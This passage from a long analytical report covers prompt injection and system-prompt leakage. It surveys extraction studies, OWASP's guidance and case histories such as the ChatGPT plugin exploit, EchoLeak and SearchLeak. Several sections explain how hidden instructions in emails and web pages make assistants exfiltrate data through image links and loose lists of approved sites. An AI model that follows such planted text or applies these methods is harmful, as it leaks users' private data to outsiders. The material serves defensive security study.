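A database never needs to interpret a surname, but the office assistant has to interpret the supplier's email to report that delivery has moved to Thursday, a difference David C doesn't discuss. The email has to influence the answer without controlling what the assistant does next. In his example, a candidate hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. A perfect separation would make the model ignore that command, but the model would still have to weigh everything the candidate claimed, true or not.

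### Can engineers build the separation into a model?

David C lists three ways researchers have tried to fix the problem. Some detect injections before the model acts on them. Others train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. A third group marks the data so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. He objects that all three approaches impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one.

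The results so far mostly support him. He reports that researchers at Microsoft made injection harder by marking data, and that even putting outside text between simple tags can help. But a mark only gives the model more evidence about where a passage came from, and a passage in the right style may outweigh that evidence. Training has achieved more. In one benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers got past Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. These rates are low, but they rise with repeated attempts, whereas repeating an attack on a parameterised query doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

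Training and marking could still improve a great deal, and neither result shows that complete separation is impossible. David C says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection, and he bases his case on current models.

The commenter who challenged Schneier conceded that models built like today's may always be somewhat confusable, but had a different architecture in mind. Such a model would need to receive the source of each passage through a channel the passage couldn't imitate, and track that source through all its later calculations. It would also need some guarantee that outside text could inform its answers without directing its actions. The commenter didn't propose a design, so the reply shows only that David C's argument doesn't cover every possible model.

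Clive Robinson, another commenter, thought the problem was more fundamental. He argued from information theory that two parties who share some knowledge can always hide a message from a third who lacks it, so no guard at a model's input or output can catch every injection. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it doesn't show that a model must obey a hidden message once it has read it, so a different architecture might still solve the problem.

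If someone found such a design, it could spread faster than parameterised queries did. Programmers had to change the database commands in millions of separate programs. A few companies make the models that most AI products use, so a new model could bring the separation to many products at once. However, those companies would have a strong reason to wait if the new design were less capable than the old one.

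### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. For example, a print service on an office network might be allowed to read every file. If an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does so because it checks its own permissions, not the employee's. The fix is to make the service check the permissions of whoever makes the request.

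This comparison fits the office assistant better than the one with SQL injection, because a stranger who can't send mail from the firm's account writes to an assistant that can. It also shifts attention from the wording of the stranger's email to what the assistant is allowed to do. The comparison applies less well when the model has no special powers. If an email merely leads the assistant to write a false summary, the user is worse off even though nobody has made a privileged request.

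The same remedy doesn't work for a language model. The print service can identify the employee who sent each request, but a model's tool call includes no reliable record of whether the user or the stranger prompted it, so software can't simply check the requester's rights.

The product as a whole may still be repairable, because the program around the model can track which texts it has supplied. Once it has supplied the stranger's text, it can treat every later request as though the stranger had made it. The privilege rule that David C recommends does this, applying the print service's remedy without establishing who made each request. Many of those requests will have come from the user, and the rule will block them too. As The Record noted, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

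## Leaked system prompts

Users have been getting AI products to reveal their system prompts since 2022. In the largest recent tests, about nine in ten apps built on commercial AI platforms still did so. The advice to developers has changed more than the products have. OWASP advises developers to stop treating the prompt as a secret. This works for passwords, which developers can move somewhere safer, but it doesn't help developers who want to keep the prompt's wording private, so people disagree about whether it amounts to a fix.

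### From a Twitter bot to public collections

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user's text could override the instructions of a program built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Within a day, Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that the same weakness could reveal those instructions. He expected this to matter commercially because a carefully written prompt might be a startup's most valuable property.

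The first leaks were mostly harmless. That same week, a Twitter bot that promoted remote work posted its own instructions, which were to respond to tweets with a positive attitude towards remote work, The Decoder reported. Anyone could have guessed these instructions from a few of the bot's tweets. By November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) had studied "prompt leaking" as a distinct attack and warned that it required little skill.

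A larger company had the same problem in February 2023, when Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to disclose its rules. They included the product's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction never to reveal it. Willison (2023) quoted another rule, which required the model to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft confirmed the leaked rules were genuine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

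Leaks began to affect independent developers in November 2023, when OpenAI let customers build and share their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs. Many of these consist of little more than a system prompt and some uploaded files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of those tested leaked their files and almost complete system prompts. A rival could use these to copy the product.

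Enthusiasts have since gathered leaked prompts into public collections. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four of these collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic published 31 of the prompts itself. The other 376 were extracted or reconstructed, and nobody outside the vendors can be sure they are accurate.

Patsakis and colleagues classified about 58% of the words in leaked system prompts as instructions for tools and procedures and about 5% as safety policy. Their classifier is rough (it was right on 35 of the 48 passages they checked), but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attacker who reads a typical prompt learns mainly how the product operates.

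### How often products disclose their prompts

Leaks are hard to measure because a model can invent a plausible prompt, and an outsider usually has nothing to compare it with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) avoided this problem in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* by giving 11 models known prompts from three public sources. They sent up to 105 attack messages for each prompt and counted an extraction as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

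On average, the attack recovered 86% of the prompts given to GPT-4 and between 68% and 95% of those given to the other models. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. The attacker could also usually tell a real prompt from an invented one, because separate attempts produced matching text when the prompt was real. Several models used markers to separate the system prompt from the user's message, but these did not prevent leaks. None of the models in this part of the study had instructions to keep the prompt private, so these recovery rates are for undefended prompts.

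In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested live custom GPTs. They took a random 5% of the 349,000 in an existing dataset, of which 14,904 were still available. Their results by category cover 4,648 of these, because they included only 200 from each of two catch-all categories. In this group, 4,318 (92.9%) leaked their instructions. The rate ranged by category from 89% for image generators to 95% for programming tools. They did not have the true prompts, so some of these leaks may have been partial or invented.

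The best recent measurement, with more platforms and more careful checks, is *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sent every attack message ten times. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the real prompt. Otherwise they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies and agreement between two researchers. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 apps (89%) leaked their prompts, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

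These studies used different products and attacks, so security may have improved somewhat between 2023 and 2026 despite the similar figures. The figures do show that the problem did not go away as models became more capable. The two surveys of live products also mostly cover small apps, whose developers may have put little effort into security.

There is less evidence about the large vendors' own products. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering prompts from all 41 models it tested, but it measured success by whether the recovered text was consistent, and a model may invent the same text repeatedly. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing attacks do worse when prompts are longer and more structured, and when the attacker sees only part of the output. This gives large agents some protection, though their developers probably wrote long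 prompts for other reasons.

### Instructions to keep quiet, and filters

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the leaking apps, or roughly 550, had this instruction. Only 136 apps did not leak. Even if all 136 had the instruction, about 80% of the apps that used it still leaked.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in three small open models. As a model writes each token, it gives some earlier tokens more weight, or "attention", and these have more influence on what it writes. The researchers measured the defensive instruction's share of attention as D / (D + A), where D is the average attention on the instruction's tokens and A is the average on the tokens of the attacker's message. The share tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply.

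They argue that the attacker's message starts with a slight advantage because it is closer in meaning to the reply the model is about to write. The exponential function that converts the model's raw scores into shares of attention then enlarges that advantage. This explanation fits the failures they saw in live apps, but a correlation in small models can't establish that larger ones fail for the same reason.

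A developer can also put a filter outside the model to block any reply that contains the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocked replies sharing any five consecutive words with the prompt. It completely stopped their basic attack on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. They then changed the attack to make the model disguise the prompt in a way the attacker could reverse. Alpaca-7B, a small model, could rarely do this, so the filter still worked. The much larger Llama-2-chat-70B did it well enough to leak between 68% and 80% of its prompts.

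That result counts against the hardening view, because the more capable model followed the attacker's instructions better and so made the filter less useful. Zhang and colleagues compared only three models, from different families, so they did not isolate the effect of capability. But the filter checks only the wording, a weakness it shares with an email filter that blocks a phrase.

Newer defences prevent more leaks but make ordinary answers worse. Yang and colleagues tested two that replace the written prompt with learned numbers that a person can't read. Leaks fell almost to zero on some models, but the quality of ordinary answers also fell sharply. Their own method keeps the written prompt and adds learned numbers after the defensive instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. On one model, it cut the average leakage score from 6.1 to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the quality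 of answers dropped only from 7.6 to 7.1.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who rewrote each message in light of earlier replies. In the hardest version, they selected the attacks whose output came closest to the true prompt, which a real attacker could not do. In that test the defence weakened, and the model disclosed much of the prompt's meaning, mostly in paraphrase. They describe their method as a mitigation with no absolute guarantee. All these defences reduce leaks without removing the cause, which is that the model has to read the prompt to follow it.

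### Publishing the prompt

A vendor can also publish its system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude chat products in August 2024, and xAI did the same for its Grok chatbot in May 2025. Nobody gains anything by extracting a prompt that is already public. Publication also gives the vendor a reason to leave out anything that attackers, customers or journalists shouldn't read.

However, Anthropic seems to publish only part of each system prompt. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of its published prompts with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Measured by matching five-word sequences, four of the leaked prompts contained at least 76% of the published text, and the fifth contained 38%. Most of the additional material concerned tools. Safety policy made up about a third of the published prompts but 9% of the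 leaked ones, so reading only the published versions would give a misleading picture of what the model is told.

The leaked versions could contain errors or additions. Their overlap with the published text is some evidence that they are genuine, but a forger could have copied that text from Anthropic's website. If they are broadly accurate, Anthropic has published its rules of behaviour but not most of its tool instructions. An attacker would learn more about what the product can do from the unpublished instructions than from the published rules.

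A vendor that publishes its system prompt relabels the leak, since the model discloses the same text as before and the vendor no longer objects. Publishing can still be a good decision, because a leak of published text does no harm and researchers can use the text to check a suspected leak. Zhang and colleagues did this with Claude 3. Their extracted prompt consistently lacked three sentences of a public version and contained one sentence that the public version didn't, possibly because Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

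### What OWASP told developers to do

OWASP first published its list of risks for language-model applications in 2023 and added system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. It attributes the risk to missing checks and to passwords stored in prompts, rather than to the leak itself.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt states a $5,000 daily transaction limit. OWASP warns that an attacker who reads the prompt may be able to get round the limit. This should be possible only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it, since a payment system that rejects larger transfers would stop the attacker anyway. OWASP therefore wants such checks made by ordinary code that gives the same result every time and that auditors can inspect. Where tasks need different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

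Its advice on passwords is simpler. If the developer of the office assistant had put the mail server's password in the prompt, the developer could move it into the program that carries out tool calls. The model would then supply only the recipient and the text, and the program would log in. The assistant may still reveal its prompt, but no rewording of the attack will make it reveal a password it has never received. This meets the strict standard for a repair, at least for leaks through the model.

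*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes the general case for this design, in which a separate vault holds the credentials. The vault then becomes a target. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored on its Spaces hosting service, and advised them to replace their credentials. But engineers can restrict access to a vault, record who uses it and replace the credentials it holds, while they have no comparable control over what a model will repeat.

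The advice is much less useful to someone whose product is the prompt. A developer can move data or calculations into code behind a tool, but the model still needs its instructions in readable form. A competitor can still copy a valuable prompt, the harm Willison foresaw in 2022. OWASP's entry is about security, so it largely omits this commercial problem.

### Is the new name an evasion?

In August 2026, OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to cover other hidden text, such as tool descriptions and passages from internal policy documents. OWASP now tells developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this text. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP rates cases from informational, the lowest level, to critical, where a leak helps an attacker run code or steal data on a large scale. SecureFlag, which sells security training, says exposure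 becomes a security issue when it materially increases what an attacker can do.

A sceptic could call this an evasion. Nine in ten apps still leak their system prompts, and a vendor that receives a report can now call it informational and do nothing. The developer who wrote the prompt is also mainly responsible for preventing harm, even though the model's maker is the one who might be able to stop the model from revealing it. *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, by the commentator whyaiman, described the new category as a wider net for the same underlying problem.

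Invicti, a security company, argues that the change "isn't cosmetic". The old name suggested that the damage ended once an attacker knew the instructions. The new entry treats a leak as making other attacks easier, since an attacker who knows which tools an agent has can aim an injection at them. OWASP would also be unlikely to widen the definition of a flaw it wanted to make disappear. It doesn't sell models, and the new sponsors OWASP (2026) announced in September include security companies, which have little to gain from playing down risks.

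The dates also count against the charge of evasion. When OWASP first listed the risk, in the 2025 edition, it already said that the prompt was not a secret. The 2026 name extended that position to other hidden text. Microsoft, by contrast, had called Bing Chat's rules confidential, and many developers still write similar instructions. The charge would be stronger against a company that promised secrecy and later said that none was needed.

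The diagnosis is correct for passwords and permissions because developers can protect both even if prompts still leak. The new name better describes the problem of leaked prompt wording but does not change it. A vendor would misuse the category if it dismissed a leak as harmless while still relying on the leaked text to enforce permissions.

Companies don't yet agree on how to classify these leaks. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms, which acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards. OpenAI's public policy says that model safety issues don't fit well in a programme that pays for individual bugs, because the company can't fix them one at a time. Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change when they published.

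### How many developers followed the advice?

Few leaked prompts now contain usable secrets. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6% of the leaking apps (about 17). That category includes private web addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so the number with a working key may be smaller. Another 2.9% revealed personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automated search for secrets on their 407 prompts. It flagged four, but they read those and found no credentials.

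These results are encouraging, but they don't show that developers moved secrets out of prompts because of OWASP's advice. Neither study has a comparable count from before 2025, and most developers may never have put a password in a prompt. People who maintain public collections may also remove credentials before posting. Even at this low rate, about 5,000 of the 349,000 custom GPTs in the earlier dataset would leak an access secret if the apps that Yang and colleagues tested were typical of them.

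There is direct evidence of repairs in a few cases. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could read their prompts. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed credentials, though the researchers don't report how many. The developer of a popular travel planner had put a key for a mapping service in the prompt and cancelled it after hearing from the researchers. Cancelling the key stops anyone from misusing it, but the repair lasts only if the developer keeps the replacement key out of the prompt.

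Agents can also leak secrets that were never in a system prompt. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like access keys, posted by 101 agents. Some may have been examples or fakes, but any real ones could have come from a settings file or a tool's output. That is a good reason to extend the advice to everything a model can read.

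Developers have been slower to accept that the prompt isn't a secret. Of the apps that leaked their prompts, 52% had instructed the model not to reveal them. Patsakis and colleagues found some written defence against injection or disclosure in prompts from 35 of 62 vendors, and most of the 35 just told the model not to disclose the prompt. Such an instruction is a problem only when the developer relies on it instead of moving sensitive information out of the prompt.

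Almost nothing is known about how many developers have moved their permission checks into code. A rule in a leaked prompt doesn't show whether the software also enforces it, and checking would usually mean trying the forbidden action on someone else's live system. Individual cases show that some developers relied on the model to enforce permissions. A 2024 vulnerability record, CVE-2024-5184, describes an email assistant that attackers could manipulate into revealing its system prompt and bypassing the controls on what it was allowed to do.

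## Hidden instructions in web pages, plugins and email

Hidden instructions harm the user, while a leaked system prompt mainly harms the developer who wrote it. An outsider who can get an assistant to read their text may be able to misuse everything the assistant can access. When researchers have demonstrated such attacks, vendors have usually blocked the route by which the stolen data left the product. People disagree about whether that fixes the flaw. The user's data is safer, but the assistant may still follow the outsider's instructions, and the outsider may find another way to extract the data.

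### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Until then, most researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake's group pointed out that a product that looks things up will read text that outsiders have planted, so an attacker needs no access to the product.

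The researchers tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications they built to search the web, handle email and store notes. The Bing Chat attack, which Willison was writing about by 1 March, used a feature of the Edge browser that let the assistant read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put their instructions in pages on their own computers so that the public wouldn't come across them. The attack worked even when the instructions were in text that a person couldn't see.

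In one session, a researcher played the user and mentioned being a journalist. The hidden text had given Bing Chat a goal but had not specified what to say. Bing Chat asked whether the journalist wrote under a real name, and later used the name when urging the journalist to follow a link. The mock applications showed what could happen once assistants had more tools. An email assistant sent the malicious message to the user's contacts, and an instruction saved in an assistant's notes took effect again in a later session.

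These were demonstrations, with no success rates reported. The attack on GitHub Copilot was much less effective in larger programs. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but accepted similar text from a web page, which explained a good deal of what followed. Microsoft had built its filter to stop hostile users, and Greshake and colleagues concluded that effective defences against hostile content were lacking.

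### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, which let outside companies offer their services inside the chat. Developers built thousands, including ones for Expedia, Instacart and Kayak, Gizmodo reported. A user could have one plugin that read web pages and another that could open a private mailbox.

Johann Rehberger showed in May 2023 why that combination was dangerous. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes first noticing that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through the Expedia plugin, though the user had only asked it to open the page. This did the user little harm. He then tried a plugin that could read the user's email, made by Zapier, a company that connects online services. A web page led ChatGPT, which he called a confused deputy, to fetch the latest message, summarise it and send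 the summary to his server.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be authenticated. ChatGPT could open links by itself, so if confirming had meant only following a link in the chat, instructions in the web page could have made ChatGPT do that too. Requiring authentication put the decision outside the model's control. A hidden instruction could still trigger a request for the mail, and a careless user could still approve it, but the attack no longer ran silently.

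The change protected only Zapier's users. Embrace The Red called for a general rule that one plugin should not be able to trigger another by default, especially for high-stakes actions. It also said that plugin developers had little or no security guidance. Each developer had to work out which threats ChatGPT would handle and which they had to handle themselves.

OpenAI withdrew plugins the following spring. Users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. Custom GPTs, whose "actions" could call outside services, replaced plugins. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI said it made the decision because users and builders had adopted GPTs, and did not mention security. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier said, also without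 mentioning security, that plugins lacked product-market fit.

The risk remained after the plugins were gone. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with them. If so, GPTs could also combine outside text with access to private services, which is what Rehberger had exploited. DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, a software vendor's account, traces the name changes from plugins to GPTs to apps and back to "plugins".

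OWASP also changed its terms. Its 2023 list had an entry called Insecure Plugin Design, for plugins that accepted unchecked input or had too much access. The 2025 edition dropped that entry. Its closest successor is Excessive Agency, which covers what OWASP now calls extensions, a general word for tools, skills and plugins. The risk of relying on an outside supplier's component fits under Supply Chain. OWASP was sensible to drop a word tied to one discontinued product, but a reader who compared only the headings could conclude that the plugin problem had been solved rather than moved to other entries.

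### Images and links that carry data out

Rehberger's attack used a plugin to send the email summary, but an attacker didn't need one. When an app displays a picture from a website, it sends the site a request that includes the picture's address, and the site's owner can record it. If hidden instructions get a model to write a picture address with private data added to it, the app sends that data to the attacker's site when it tries to load the picture. The user doesn't have to click anything and may see only a broken image. A link can send data in the same way, but only if somebody opens it.

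A model may do this for a harmless reason. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT may offer a link to a car-search site with "London" in the address, and opening it reveals to the site where the user lives. Blocking all such links would remove a useful feature, which is one reason vendors have looked for less drastic fixes.

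Rehberger reported the image route in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI marked it "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. Eight months later, OpenAI added a check, which Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes. Before showing a picture, the ChatGPT website checked with an OpenAI server that the address was safe. Rehberger welcomed the change but could still leak a few characters at a time. The iPhone app had no check because OpenAI had built it into the website, so each app would need its own version. OpenAI didn't explain how it determined which addresses were safe. Willison called the solution half-baked and predicted that a creative attacker would get round it.

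In December 2024, the security company Tenable found a way around url_safe, ChatGPT's link check. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always approved links from Microsoft's search engine Bing, although those links can forward visitors to any site that Bing lists. Rehberger published a similar finding during the same period, which suggests that the gap wasn't hard to find. Tenable asked OpenAI for updates six times between mid-December and early March, and the problem was still unresolved when Tenable published its report.

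Other vendors had the same weakness. Writer.com, which sold a "secure" AI platform for businesses, received a report in November 2023 and replied six days later that it didn't consider this a security issue. It had apparently closed the route by 18 December. Google took about four months to fix its research assistant NotebookLM, and released the fix two days after Willison wrote about the flaw. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of cases he had collected. "Promptly" seems generous for these examples, though vendors may have fixed many of the others faster.

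### Repeated repairs to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and company files, has had the longest series of related fixes in one product. In February 2024 a researcher reported that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed this in July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

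In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Copilot without the victim clicking anything, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and produce an answer that leaked company data as soon as it appeared on the screen.

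Microsoft had several safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but it missed an email worded as normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them. A browser rule called a content security policy allowed pictures only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch other addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker through Microsoft's own service.

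Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before anyone had published the attack, and customers had to do nothing. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the attack. This supports the hardening view, since researchers and the vendor dealt with a severe flaw before it did any known harm. The fix also seems to have covered somewhat more than the demonstrated attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping the relevant kinds of links and images from external content and added options to restrict Copilot's external communication.

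They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Rehberger's 2023 demonstration seems to qualify as an earlier case, since ChatGPT and Zapier were also live products and researchers carried out both attacks. EchoLeak was still a serious advance, because the victim never had to visit the attacker's page or click a link.

A year later, the final step of EchoLeak worked again in a different form. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described an attack that put malicious instructions in a link to Microsoft's own website. Clicking the link made Copilot search the victim's mail and files. Microsoft's filter neutralised pictures in the answer only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the picture. The list of approved sites included Bing, which had a feature that fetched pictures from elsewhere.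 Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. The Next Web dates its public identifier, CVE-2026-42824, to 4 June.

SearchLeak was a different bug from EchoLeak, with another route for the instructions and a new race between browser and filter. But both attacks ended with an approved Microsoft service passing the data on. By Stone's standard, a comprehensive fix for EchoLeak would have covered every approved service that fetches addresses chosen by someone else.

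Microsoft's newer products created more ways for data to leak. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain external images, so opening one could leak links to the user's files. A rule for the chat window wouldn't cover this leak because it happened in the mail program.

The table lists these cases and others from Willison's archive. "Not known" in the last column is weak evidence that a fix held, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts to bypass one.

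| Product and route | Disclosure | Vendor response | Did a later report reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, images | Reported April 2023 | "Won't fix"; partial check in December 2023 | Yes; Tenable got past the check in December 2024 |
| Google Bard, images | Public November 2023 | Google said it had fixed the reported case | Similar flaws appeared in Google's NotebookLM and AI Studio in 2024 |
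| Writer.com, images | Reported November 2023 | Denied a security issue; apparently fixed in December 2023 | Not known |
| Amazon Q for Business, links | Public January 2024 | Stopped displaying links | Not known |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, links | Reported February 2024 | Fixed July 2024 | Yes; EchoLeak got links past the filter in 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, images (EchoLeak) | Reported January 2025, public June 2025 | Fixed May 2025 | Yes, in part; SearchLeak used another approved Microsoft service |
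| Salesforce Agentforce, images | Public September 2025 | Corrected its approved sites and restricted the agent's links | Not known |
| Superhuman, images | Public January 2026 | Fixed as a high-priority incident | Not known |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, images (SearchLeak) | Public June 2026 | Patched | Not known |
| Claude, opening web pages | Public July 2026 | Stopped Claude following links found in pages it had opened | Not known |
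| Copilot Personal, opening web pages (CoSnitch) | Reported December 2025, public August 2026 | Patched August 2026 | Not known |

### Why lists of approved sites kept failing

Many of these products already restricted where pictures could come from. The attacks succeeded because the restrictions allowed reputable sites, including ones where an outsider could read the data sent there.

Google's Bard chatbot accepted pictures from Google's own domains, but one of those domains let anybody run a small program. Writer.com approved a hosting service that any customer could use. Superhuman, an email app, approved the domain that hosts Google Forms, which can record what people send. Salesforce had approved one of its own domains and then let the registration lapse, so the researchers bought it. In January 2026, Willison reported the same kind of mistake in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Cowork's list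 of approved domains included Anthropic's service for developers, where an attacker with an account could receive uploaded files.

If the vendor only deletes one site from the list, it stops the demonstrated attack, but the same method can still work through another site. Salesforce did more by auditing the whole list and adding a second control on links that its agent generated. Amazon went furthest by stopping Amazon Q from displaying links at all. This was less convenient for users, but attackers could no longer reopen that route by rewording an instruction or exploiting a badly chosen site.

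Anthropic tried a different rule for Claude's tool for opening web pages. Claude can open an address only if it matches one that the user typed or that a search returned, and ordinary code enforces this. A hidden instruction to attach private data to an address therefore fails, however persuasive it is. Willison thought this was well designed, and it did stop the usual attack.

The original version also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, the researcher behind the July 2026 case, used this to extract personal details. An attacker's site could offer Claude a set of links, and the ones it chose revealed information without Claude ever writing a forbidden address. Rehberger had exploited much the same principle on a small scale in ChatGPT in 2023. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting Claude follow such links. It paid no reward because it said it had already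 found the problem itself.

This both supports and complicates the design view. The code worked exactly as Anthropic specified, and the repair was a clear change to a rule that required no retraining. But a limit outside the model works only as well as its designer understands how information can escape. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison quoted Anthropic's own warning of "residual risk" and noted that finding sites that can't leak data is tricky.

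### Browser agents

This problem is much harder for an AI browser, because it has to open new web addresses and often does so while the user is logged in to email, shops and a bank. A rule about pictures covers very little of the data it can send.

In October 2025, the company behind the Brave browser described attacks that had worked on two rival browsers. Perplexity's Comet followed text in a screenshot that was too faint for a person to notice, and sent the user's email address to an outside site. Fellou followed visible instructions on a page the user had told it to visit, opening Gmail and passing on the subject of a recent message. Willison couldn't tell from Brave's report whether either vendor had fixed its product, and remained deeply sceptical of browser agents in general.

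Two limits that Google had written into the code of Antigravity, its coding tool with a browser agent, failed in November 2025. The first stopped the normal file tools from reading a file of passwords, but it did not cover the command line, and the model found that it could read the file that way. The second restricted the browser agent to a list of approved sites, but the default list was too broad and included a public service for recording web requests.

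Some browser-agent flaws involve no hidden text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports Manifold Security's finding that any other browser extension could start any of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including ones that read Gmail, Google Docs and the user's calendar. Claude for Chrome started these tasks on a click without checking that a person had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Ordinary software has had similar bugs for decades, and developers can fix this one completely by checking the click. It does more damage in an agent because one forged click gives access to so much private data.

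Blocking the routes attackers use to extract data also doesn't prevent harmful actions that send them no secrets. For example, OpenAI's test attack made Atlas send the user's resignation to the chief executive, a legitimate recipient, by a normal route.

### What OpenAI restricted in 2026

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) sets out a stricter principle for links. An agent may load an address automatically only if an independent index of the web already contains that exact address. A program builds the index by scanning public pages, without access to anyone's conversations. An address that existed before a conversation is much less likely to contain something the user said during that conversation. If the address isn't in the index, the agent either looks for another site or shows the user a warning.

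OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because such sites often forward visitors elsewhere, which was the weakness Tenable had reported. Strict lists also produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Tenable's report, but checking exact addresses should remove the need for a blanket exemption like the one for Bing. False alarms remain possible because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

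By March the check, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covered pages and bookmarks that Atlas opens and the searches of ChatGPT's research tool, Deep Research. OpenAI says that in most attacks it knows of, the model's training makes it refuse, and the check handles the cases where the model is fooled. It says the check is meant to stop data from leaking through a web address without the user noticing, but doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or prevent a deceived user from approving a transfer.

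Lockdown Mode restricts far more. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations on 13 February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, stops ChatGPT from retrieving pictures from the web or downloading files for analysis, and prevents code written in its Canvas editor from accessing the internet. OpenAI disabled a feature entirely if it couldn't give a strong guarantee for it.

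The setting has gaps in its coverage, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, so administrators have to decide which are safe. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which lets them drop the protection just when a blocked feature would be useful.

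The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced at the same time warn users about certain network features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, but don't restrict anything. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that better security has sufficiently reduced the risk. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether the feature was fixed or only had its label removed unless OpenAI publishes the evidence.

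### Does closing the exit fix the flaw?

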